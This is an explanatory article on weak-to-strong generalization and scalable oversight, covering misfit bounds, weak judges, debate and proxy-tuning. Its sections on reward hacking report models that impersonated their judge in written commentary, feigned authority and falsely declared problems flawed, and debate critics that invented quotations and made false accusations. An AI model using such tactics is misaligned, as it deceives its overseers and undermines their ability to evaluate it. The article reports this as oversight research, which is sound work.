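| True class | c | Supervisor's error | Student's disagreement with the labels | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 9% | 4% |
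| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

On negative reviews, the bound is below the rule's error (a tighter version gives 5%), and the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes. On positive reviews, the rule made more mistakes, and correct labels surrounded them less closely. The bound did not guarantee an improvement there, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. On unlabeled reviews, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, far better than guessing. The theory predicted where the student would beat the rule and where it would not, but this was only one dataset, and the search for the value of c was approximate.

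*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses another reason to expect correction. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, so if the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation of the labels, the student may learn it without learning scattered errors. By the same reasoning, a simple mistake, such as refusing travel costs to every client over 65, should also be easy to learn.

In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students. This is encouraging, but human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, a concern OpenAI calls imitation saliency. A model that has learned to predict human writing can fit every human label, right or wrong, by predicting what the person would say. In OpenAI's early tests, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, which gives the concern some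 support.

### The misfit inequality

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) connects the student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor, called the misfit. The result applies to predicting numbers, such as the size of a deduction, with error measured as the average squared difference.

Let f be the correct function, w the supervisor and s the student. Write ‖a − b‖² for the average squared difference between two functions, and ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of their product. Let V be the set of functions that the student can learn. The theorem needs three conditions:

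- The student is the function in V closest to the supervisor.
- V is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V.
- V contains the correct function f.

Under these conditions:

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖w − f‖² − ‖w − s‖²

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The proof is short:

1. Start at the student s and move a small fraction t of the way towards f. Because V is convex and contains both, the new function s + t(f − s) is also in V.
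2. The student was already the closest function to w, so this move can't bring it any closer: ‖w − s − t(f − s)‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖².
3. Expanding the square gives −2t⟨w − s, f − s⟩ + t²‖f − s‖² ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨w − s, f − s⟩ ≤ 0.
4. Now split the supervisor's error at s: ‖w − f‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² − 2⟨w − s, f − s⟩. By step 3, the last part adds zero or more, so ‖w − f‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − f‖². Rearranging gives the inequality.

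Suppose two clients have the same medical costs and should each deduct $4,000. The small model's labels are $3,000 for one and $7,000 for the other. In thousands of dollars, its errors are 1 and 3, so its average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The strong model represents the two cases as identical, so it can only give both the same figure, and the figure that best fits the labels is $5,000. The misfit, its average squared difference from the labels, is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The strong model's own average squared error is 1, which equals the small model's error minus the misfit (5 − 4).

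If the small model had instead output $7,000 for both clients, the student would have copied it perfectly, and both the misfit and the improvement would have been zero.

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely followed the misfit in simulations and in predicting properties of molecules, but did not match it exactly. On one dataset, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they trained students with eight supervisors. Every student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of 1.07 to 1.24. The exact inequality assumes unlimited data and a student that can represent the truth, and a real experiment has neither. The supervisor's error minus the misfit was still a useful guide, since the student for which it was smallest also had the lowest error. But calculating it requires correct answers, because they are needed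 to measure the supervisor's true error.

The condition that V contains the truth matters because, without it, some of the student's disagreement with the supervisor may come from the student's own limitations. Li and Cai construct two indistinguishable situations in which the misfit is 1, but the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one and 1 higher in the other.

Convexity holds if training changes only a final linear layer, but usually fails if training changes the whole network, because the average of two networks' outputs may be a function that no network of that size can compute. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy. They also relax the convexity condition by averaging k strong models, which adds an error that vanishes as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization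 via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives similar inequalities by a different method. In its ideal case, the student matches the average of many possible teachers, which is a reason to combine labels from several supervisors.

A large model poses a more basic problem. If V is so broad that it contains the supervisor's own function, the closest student is an exact copy, and the inequality no longer guarantees any gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related limit for classification: the student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces that disagreement, and with it the student's possible gain. A large language model has enough capacity to copy a small one, so it can surpass its supervisor only if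 something about the training prevents copying.

### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

The simplest safeguard is to stop early. In the 2023 OpenAI experiments on reward modelling, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Weak labels did not reliably identify that point, and using them to choose when to stop gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping there.

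Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that this can happen in small image-recognition networks. Suppose some pictures of dogs show the face, some show only the tail, and many show both. The weak network can learn faces but not tails, so it does no better than chance on pictures that show only a tail. Its labels are good on pictures that show both, and from these the strong network learns what a tail looks like, so it can classify the tail-only pictures correctly despite their random labels. With plenty of data, the strong network's error on new pictures falls almost to zero while it still disagrees with many training labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the strong network fitted all the labels, its error rose almost to the weak network's level.

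With less data, the student fits all of the labels, partly by memorising irrelevant details of each picture. It still does well on new pictures if it has enough examples, but with too few it relies mostly on memorisation and does worse.

In theory, stopping the student's training at the right time can produce a large gain. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would divide the student's by four. This matches a known limit on how much a student can improve in such networks. With other stopping times or more complicated target functions, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

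In all of these theories the student has some advantage over the teacher, such as better features, a larger network, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) examines whether the student needs any such advantage. The teacher and student are linear models with the same inputs and the same training rule. Each takes the smallest weights that fit its data exactly, with no early stopping or regularisation. The student can still beat the teacher if it is trained on the right number of teacher-labelled examples.

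Suppose each model has 1,000 weights and the student trains on 300 examples labeled by the teacher. Those examples determine only 300 independent combinations of the teacher's weights, and the student sets the rest to zero. It loses some of the signal the teacher learned and some of the noise the teacher picked up from its own data. If it loses more noise than signal, it does better than the teacher. With 1,000 independent examples it would reproduce the teacher exactly, and with very few it would learn almost nothing. The range of example counts that lets the student beat the teacher depends on the amount of noise and how the inputs vary, and it can split into two separate ranges.

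They then gave the student a larger network than the teacher. The scarcer resource, examples or network size, determined how much of the teacher's error the student filtered out. Adding too many examples removed the gain when examples were scarce, but more examples helped when network size was the constraint. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of distillation in language models in which extra teacher-labelled examples also eventually removed the student's advantage.

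These results make a positive PGR harder to interpret. A student that beats its supervisor may be using knowledge from pre-training, or it may only be filtering out noise, which a model no stronger than the supervisor can also do. Training a fresh copy of the weak model on the same weak labels can help distinguish the two. If the copy beats the supervisor by as much as the strong student does, the experiment provides little evidence about the strong model's hidden abilities.

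### Unfamiliar data and misleading cues

Most experiments train the supervisor and the student on the same kind of data. In practice, a supervisor may have to label cases unlike any it has seen, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by training weak models on ordinary photographs and having them label ones with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its weak supervisor.

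Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples that all the weak models label identically. It then trains on all the examples, labelled with a weighted average of the weak models' predictions. Training alternates between updating the student and moving weight towards the weak models whose predictions agree best with the student's. RAVEN improved on the best alternative method by 55% in image classification and 57% in text classification. In most cases it gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model without access to the correct answers. This weighting depends on the labels in the first stage being mostly correct, because the student trained on them determines which weak models gain weight.

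A spurious correlation can mislead a supervisor even on familiar data. In the accounting firm's old files, necessary dental treatment might nearly always come with a hospital bill, so the small model would learn to allow hospital bills and reject others. It would be right about most clients but wrong about the minority who had necessary treatment elsewhere. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), the student's gain depends on how common such minority cases are in the supervisor's data and in the student's data, and on how similar the two models are. The paper's remedy is to retrain the student on examples selected by confidence, which doesn't require anyone to identify the minority cases. This substantially improved results on image datasets in which one group greatly outnumbered another.

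### A false belief that every supervisor shares

Suppose the law allows people to deduct a certain home-nursing cost, but every accountant and every small model mistakenly labels it non-deductible. The firm trains a strong model on all of their labels to handle these claims.

The student may well represent the right answer, since its pre-training data included the statute. But the data also included many accountants' explanations of why the cost doesn't count, so the student represents the popular answer at least as well. There are no correctly labelled home-nursing claims to correct it. It can also learn the simple rule "never allow this cost" early in training, so stopping sooner is unlikely to help. If the student copies the rule, the misfit on these claims is zero.

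Adding supervisors doesn't help either. Averaging their labels removes errors that differ between supervisors, but not this one, which they all share. RAVEN would treat the claims as easy examples because all the supervisors agree on them. Li and Cai's proof implies that the labels would be the same if the law did forbid the deduction.

The confidence loss gives the student some chance of avoiding the experts' error. If the student starts out confident that the law allows the deduction, its own answer can outweigh the labels, provided it reports what it has learned. But the firm would then have a model that contradicts every expert on one type of cost, and it couldn't tell from the disagreement whether the model was right or had misread the statute. Checking a few returns won't settle this if the accountant who checks them has the same false belief. The firm needs evidence from outside the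 group of experts, such as the statute or a court ruling.

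## Rewards and critiques from a weaker judge

A strong model trained on weak labels learns from the weaker model's answers. The accounting firm could instead have the strong model prepare the returns and the small model score or criticise them. The small model then only has to recognise a good deduction rather than work out the right one itself, and the strong model learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. In RLHF, the scores usually come from a reward model, which Burns and colleagues found hard to train on weak labels. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model as the judge.

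### When checking is easier than producing

The argument for a weak judge is that checking an answer usually takes less skill than producing one. For example, writing a program that sorts a million records quickly may be hard, but it takes little skill to run it on a few lists and see whether the output is in order.

Checking an answer is also easier than producing one for models that only read the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. Part of this difference is luck, since a guessed yes-or-no verdict is far more likely to be correct than a guessed program.

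A long argument with one subtle false step is much harder to check. Suppose a judge reads a 40-step argument about a client's tax residence and is right about each step 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the argument is sound, the judge accepts every step with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and raises at least one false alarm the other 87% of the time. If one step is false, it raises at least one alarm 99% of the time. An alarm is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is unsound, but a judge that ignores single alarms will often miss the false step.

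Even a judge that finds the false step may not know whether the final answer is wrong, because a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that a judge that must rule on the final answer may then need to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the advantage of checking.

### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

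Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the simplest version, training repeats four steps:

1. The strong model writes solutions to a problem.
2. The judge reads each solution, without the answer key, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
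3. The share of favourable votes becomes the solution's reward.
4. The training procedure changes the strong model's weights to make highly rewarded solutions more likely. The judge stays frozen.

The judge may give its highest scores to wrong answers that fool it. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and the judge gives each of them 0.8. Another 28% contain ordinary mistakes and get 0.4. The last 2% are wrong but so persuasive that they get 0.95. If the firm samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it is right is 0.98ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ. This is the chance that none of the answers is a persuasive mistake, minus the chance that all of them are ordinary mistakes.

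| Answers sampled | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 92% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 13% |

Picking the weaker judge's top-scoring answer from four mostly removes ordinary mistakes, but picking from 100 nearly always turns up a persuasive mistake. The score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so someone who sees only the score can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

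The research group Arcadia Alignment found the same pattern in 2026 when it had a weaker open model score solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On programming problems, choosing from up to 20 solutions raised the judge's score but lowered accuracy. But it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles, so heavy selection doesn't always make results worse. The experiments covered only 28 questions.

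Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection because it changes what the model writes, which can make persuasive mistakes much more common than 2%. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The strong model started slightly below that and peaked at 72.6%, but its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, a failure known as reward hacking. A copy rewarded for matching the answer key peaked at 77.3%.

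The strong model had learned to write commentary that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions included this commentary by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Human judges can be misled too. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF encouraged convincing but false answers.

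When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. They suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

Two simple remedies made things worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Stopping training at the peak would help, but finding the peak requires correct answers, as it does with weak labels.

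### Learning from a weak critic

A critique can be useful even if the critic can't tell whether the whole answer is right. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy critique distillation to turn critiques into training data. "On-policy" means the critiques concern the strong model's own current answers.

For each question, the strong model writes eight answers, and the weak model criticises each one. The strong model then uses each critique to revise the corresponding answer. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

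Suppose the strong model deducted $4,000 of medical costs, and the small model's critique, f, was "Check whether insurance paid any of this." With the critique in its input, the strong model gives "$4,000" a lower probability when it rereads its original answer. Training teaches the model to do the same without the critique. For each token of the original answer y, the method minimises

KL( π(· | x, y₍before₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍before₎) )

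Here π gives the strong model's probabilities for the next token, y₍before₎ is the answer so far, and KL measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. After each pass through the data, the updated model writes new answers and the weak model criticises them, so the critiques address the strong model's current mistakes.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a critic with 3.8 billion weights raised the average accuracy of a model with 14 billion from 61.6% to 68.7%, and the gain lasted until the end of training. On science questions, a smaller pair of models improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes but fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The science test had only 121 questions, so the final gain of 1.1 points is too small to mean much.

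It is also unclear how much the critic contributed. In a preliminary test, Jin and colleagues gave critiques to a frozen strong model and let it revise 16 answers to each IFEval question. At least one of the 16 was right on 90.8% of questions, compared with 77.8% without revision. When they instead reused a critique that had made a correct answer wrong, where one existed, the figure was still 88.0%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from having a second try, but they did not test revision without a critique. On difficult science questions, critiques raised the figure from 83.8% to 90.4%, but the harmful critiques removed the whole gain.

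Like trust functions, the filter needs known answers, so it suits the accounting firm better than an overseer.

### Scoring each reasoning step

A judge can also score each step of an answer, and a model that does this is called a process reward model. Scoring steps matters in biology, where a model may correctly guess that switching off one gene affects another but invent the mechanism.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, trained one without expert labels. A model with 4 billion weights wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning about how gene changes affect cells. A model with 32 billion weights then labelled each step under three prompts, and several smaller models tried to complete the reasoning from that step. If more than half of a smaller model's attempts reached the known answer, the step counted as good. A majority vote combined the labels.

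To estimate which labels were reliable, Chan and colleagues measured how much the labellers agreed on each step and on the 20 most similar steps. They used both measures to choose a balanced set of 100,000 training examples. The resulting scorer then chose among eight answers about a type of cell absent from its training data. Its average F1, which penalises both missed effects and false alarms, was about 64.5%, slightly better than the 64.0% from training on all 351,000 examples. A majority vote among the answers scored 55.6%. But when a different model wrote the answers, training on the full dataset scored 70.6%, compared with 68.4% to 69.7% for the selected examples.

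The step labels are weak in the sense of being noisy, but the largest labeller was eight times the size of the model it helped train, and all the labellers used the correct final answers. The scorer only chose among eight answers, and nobody trained a model to maximise its scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether step-level rewards are harder to exploit.

### Panels and debates

Combining several weak models should help if they make different mistakes. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tested this with models that labelled science questions. Combining 17 copies of GPT2-small, trained on different samples, raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the largest student, GPT2-XL, stayed at 68.2%. With seven copies of a larger supervisor, the same student gained less than a percentage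 point.

Another way to help a weak judge is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two strong models argue for different answers, and the weaker judge decides which is right. This should help the judge if refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for one answer without an opponent.

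Debate has worked best when the judge lacks information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote passages, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. In the accounting example, a debater could quote the statute that allows the home-nursing deduction.

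The evidence is more mixed when the judge can see all the information but finds the problem hard. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. But this comparison favors debate, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer misleads the judge unopposed. When the judge had all the information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

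Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer by letting the strong model defend its own answer in both debate and consultancy. In debate, a second copy of the model could agree or disagree. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 score over consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
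|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two changes were within the noise. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did real checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% of them in debates. Where debate helped, essentially all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds added nothing.

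This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. But it suggests that, before paying for debates, the accounting firm could use old returns to test whether the strong model spots errors that the small one misses.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison of human and model judges, and the humans had the advantage. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct human judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the share after consultancy was about 50%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because judges who set aside their beliefs and guessed at random would have reached 50%.

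Model judges without an implanted belief started much higher, and debate affected them differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When people voted after a debate, with more confident votes counting for more, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of panels of model judges, and increasing their size from three to seven didn't help. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer during discussion than a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

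*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) casts some doubt on the premise that truth has an advantage in argument. It reports that language models persuaded unsure people equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. In a debate, an opponent can challenge the false claim, but an overseer of superhuman systems will often be unsure what is true.

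### Training models to debate

The debates discussed so far only helped judges reach verdicts, but the original proposal was to use those verdicts as rewards. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could also prevent reward hacking. One copy of the strong model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and the judge read both. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so each gained only at the other's expense. Training updated the same weights for both roles.

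Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training with the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, so the researchers didn't need correct answers to decide when to stop training. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, a single critique helped less, but letting the solver reply to it made up for much of the loss.

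However, the critics did not become honest. Without a word limit, they wrote so much that the judge almost always sided with them, so Kenton and colleagues required critiques to be 50 to 150 words long. Telling the critic in its prompt to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured attacking those solutions. Against the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and wrote false accusations in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues think that without limits like the one on length, training models to debate will probably teach them to exploit the judge.

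They also tried rewarding a critic only when it led the judge to the correct verdict. The strong model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or rarely changed. The problems were all in mathematics and had definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge would find it harder to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones on questions of value or opinion, but they have not yet tested debate training on such questions.

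## Shifting the strong model's token probabilities with a small model

A judge's scores change a strong model only if someone can train that model. If the accounting firm has access to the strong model's token probabilities, it can use its small model to shift them instead. The firm wants only what the small model learned from the firm's files, which it can isolate by comparing the small model with a copy from before that training. Averaging the strong and small models' probabilities would also bring in the small model's weaker knowledge of tax law.

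### The log-ratio

The log-ratio is the difference between the log-probabilities that the tuned and untuned copies give to the same text:

Δ(y | x) = log π_tuned(y | x) − log π_untuned(y | x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. If tuning raises the probability of a phrase from 2% to 8%, the phrase's log-ratio is log 4, or about 1.4. If tuning leaves the probability unchanged, the log-ratio is zero, however likely the phrase is. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

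Reinforcement learning gives the log-ratio a more exact meaning. Suppose training maximises the average reward r(x, y) minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_untuned)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use a known result about the best model under this objective, which takes four steps to derive:

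1. Define π*(y | x) = π_untuned(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Solve this for r(x, y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models match. The best model is therefore π*.
4. Take logarithms in step 1: log π*(y | x) − log π_untuned(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

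The log-ratio is therefore the reward divided by β, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. If β is 0.5 and one answer's log-ratio is 2 higher than another's, its reward is 1 higher.

Training in practice doesn't reach the best possible model, and a model tuned on example answers may never have been trained on a reward. In those cases the log-ratio only approximates a reward that would explain how the model changed.

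### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, add the small pair's difference to the strong model's logits, the raw scores that software converts into probabilities:

s = s_strong + s_tuned − s_untuned

This is the same as multiplying each of the strong model's probabilities by the ratio of the tuned to the untuned probability, then rescaling so that they sum to 1.

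Suppose the strong model has written "The cost of the massage chair is" and only three tokens can come next. The firm's rule treats such purchases as personal.

| Next token | Strong model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Strong × ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deductible | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| personal | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
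| unclear | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

"Personal" is now the most likely token. If the strong model had been more certain, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, "deductible" would still have had a probability of 0.84. The firm can steer more strongly by multiplying the log-ratio by a larger weight α. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.2 to 2 on questions that invite common misconceptions, answers became steadily more truthful. Answers were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because models steered more strongly declined to answer more often.

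Their main experiment steered the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 using two 7-billion-weight versions, one from before training as a chatbot and one from after. For programming, they used a 7-billion-weight model tuned on code instead. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, proxy-tuned | Large, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
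| Arithmetic word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Writing Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science programming | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Newer models have long overtaken these, but comparing the columns is still useful. Across five measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety, proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned model and the chatbot of the same size. It closed 97% of the gap in following instructions but only 53% in arithmetic.

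Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Small Language Models*, had independently used the same arithmetic, which they call emulated fine-tuning. They wanted to separate the gains of larger pre-training from those of tuning. Combining a large untuned model with a small tuned one captured most of the improvement in factual accuracy from tuning the large model itself. They could also trade helpfulness against harmlessness while the model was running, without retraining it.

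### Searching instead of changing probabilities

Zhou and colleagues use the log-ratio to choose between pieces of text that the strong model has already written. Their search keeps W partial answers at a time and repeats three steps:

1. The strong model writes K different continuations of each partial answer, each L tokens long.
2. The small pair computes the log-ratio of every extended answer, counting from its first token.
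3. The software keeps the W answers with the highest log-ratios and discards the rest.

When all the remaining answers are complete, the search returns the one with the highest log-ratio. With W and K both set to 4, the strong model writes 16 continuations in each round, so the method takes far more compute than writing one answer.

Under the same theory, the log-ratio of a partial answer tracks the expected reward of the finished answer, which allows for the chance that a weak opening leads to a good conclusion. The search can therefore drop poor drafts early, whereas ordinary best-of-n sampling has to complete all of them.

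On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the search raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The small models that did the scoring won only about 10% of the time. These 2024 gains were modest, but the strong models' developers had already tuned them, whereas Liu and colleagues steered an untuned Llama 2.

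Every piece of text in the search comes from the strong model, so the search can't produce something that model would almost never write. This also makes the search safer, although Zhou and colleagues warn that using shorter pieces and more candidates can over-optimise the score, much as picking from too many answers does with a weak judge. Proxy-tuning can produce text the strong model would almost never write. When Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs, the steered large models used that format more than 99.7% of the time.

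### Token probabilities and shared vocabularies

Proxy-tuning needs the strong model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, but Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 when the service showed only the five most likely tokens. They limited the test to multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D mattered, and trained the small model on articles retrieved for those questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the tuned small model scored only 37.2%. They couldn't steer longer answers because the service always started a new reply instead of continuing a partial one. The search doesn't need token probabilities from the strong model, but it does need a service that can continue a partial answer.

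The models must also usually share a vocabulary. If the strong model has a single token for "refund" and the small model splits it into "re" and "fund", the small model has no matching token score to add to the strong model's. The search avoids this problem because the small pair scores text, which it can split into its own tokens.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to use proxy-tuning on models with different tokenizers. The method converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, which in English is usually one letter. Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 0.5, "rebate" 0.3 and "balance" 0.2. The next letter is "r" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2. If the software picks "r", then "e" is certain, and after "re" the next letter is "f" with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.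 To do this correctly in the middle of a word, the software adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that could cover the text so far. It leaves out sequences that the model's own tokenizer would never produce, which keeps the number manageable. Because all the models then give probabilities for the same set of bytes, the software can add and subtract their scores.

Hayase and colleagues steered an untuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, using a pair of OLMo 2 models with about a billion each. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, compared with 51.9% for the small tuned model. On general knowledge, it rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small tuned model. The method is slower because the models generate text one byte at a time, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters. It also needs the strong model's token probabilities,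 so it can't be used with a service that withholds them.

### Training the strong model with the same signal

Even with a shared vocabulary, steering every token requires running three models. In *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a steered model produced 2,400 tokens a second, compared with 5,600 for the strong model alone. If the firm can change the strong model's weights, it can train the strong model to reproduce the small pair's changes to token probabilities, then stop using the small models.

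*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao et al., 2026) introduced Direct-OPD, which uses the log-ratio as a reward. The strong model writes an answer, and at each position the small pair computes the log-ratio for the strong model's most likely tokens. Training makes tokens with a positive log-ratio more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while a KL penalty keeps the strong model near its starting point. This stage needs no answer key, but the small model had already learned mathematics from checked answers.

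Reinforcement learning raised the small model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%. The model has 1.5 billion weights. Applying its log-ratio then raised a 7-billion-weight model from 56.7% to 63.1% and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%, although both had already scored higher than the tuned small model. When Feng and colleagues instead trained the 7-billion-weight model to imitate the tuned small model, its score fell to about 50%.

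The transfer took about four hours on eight graphics processors, not counting the small model's own reinforcement learning, which took about 160 hours on 32 processors in a related experiment. Training the larger model directly took about 320 hours, so the transfer saved roughly half the time on a single model. Reusing the small pair on several strong models would save a larger share.

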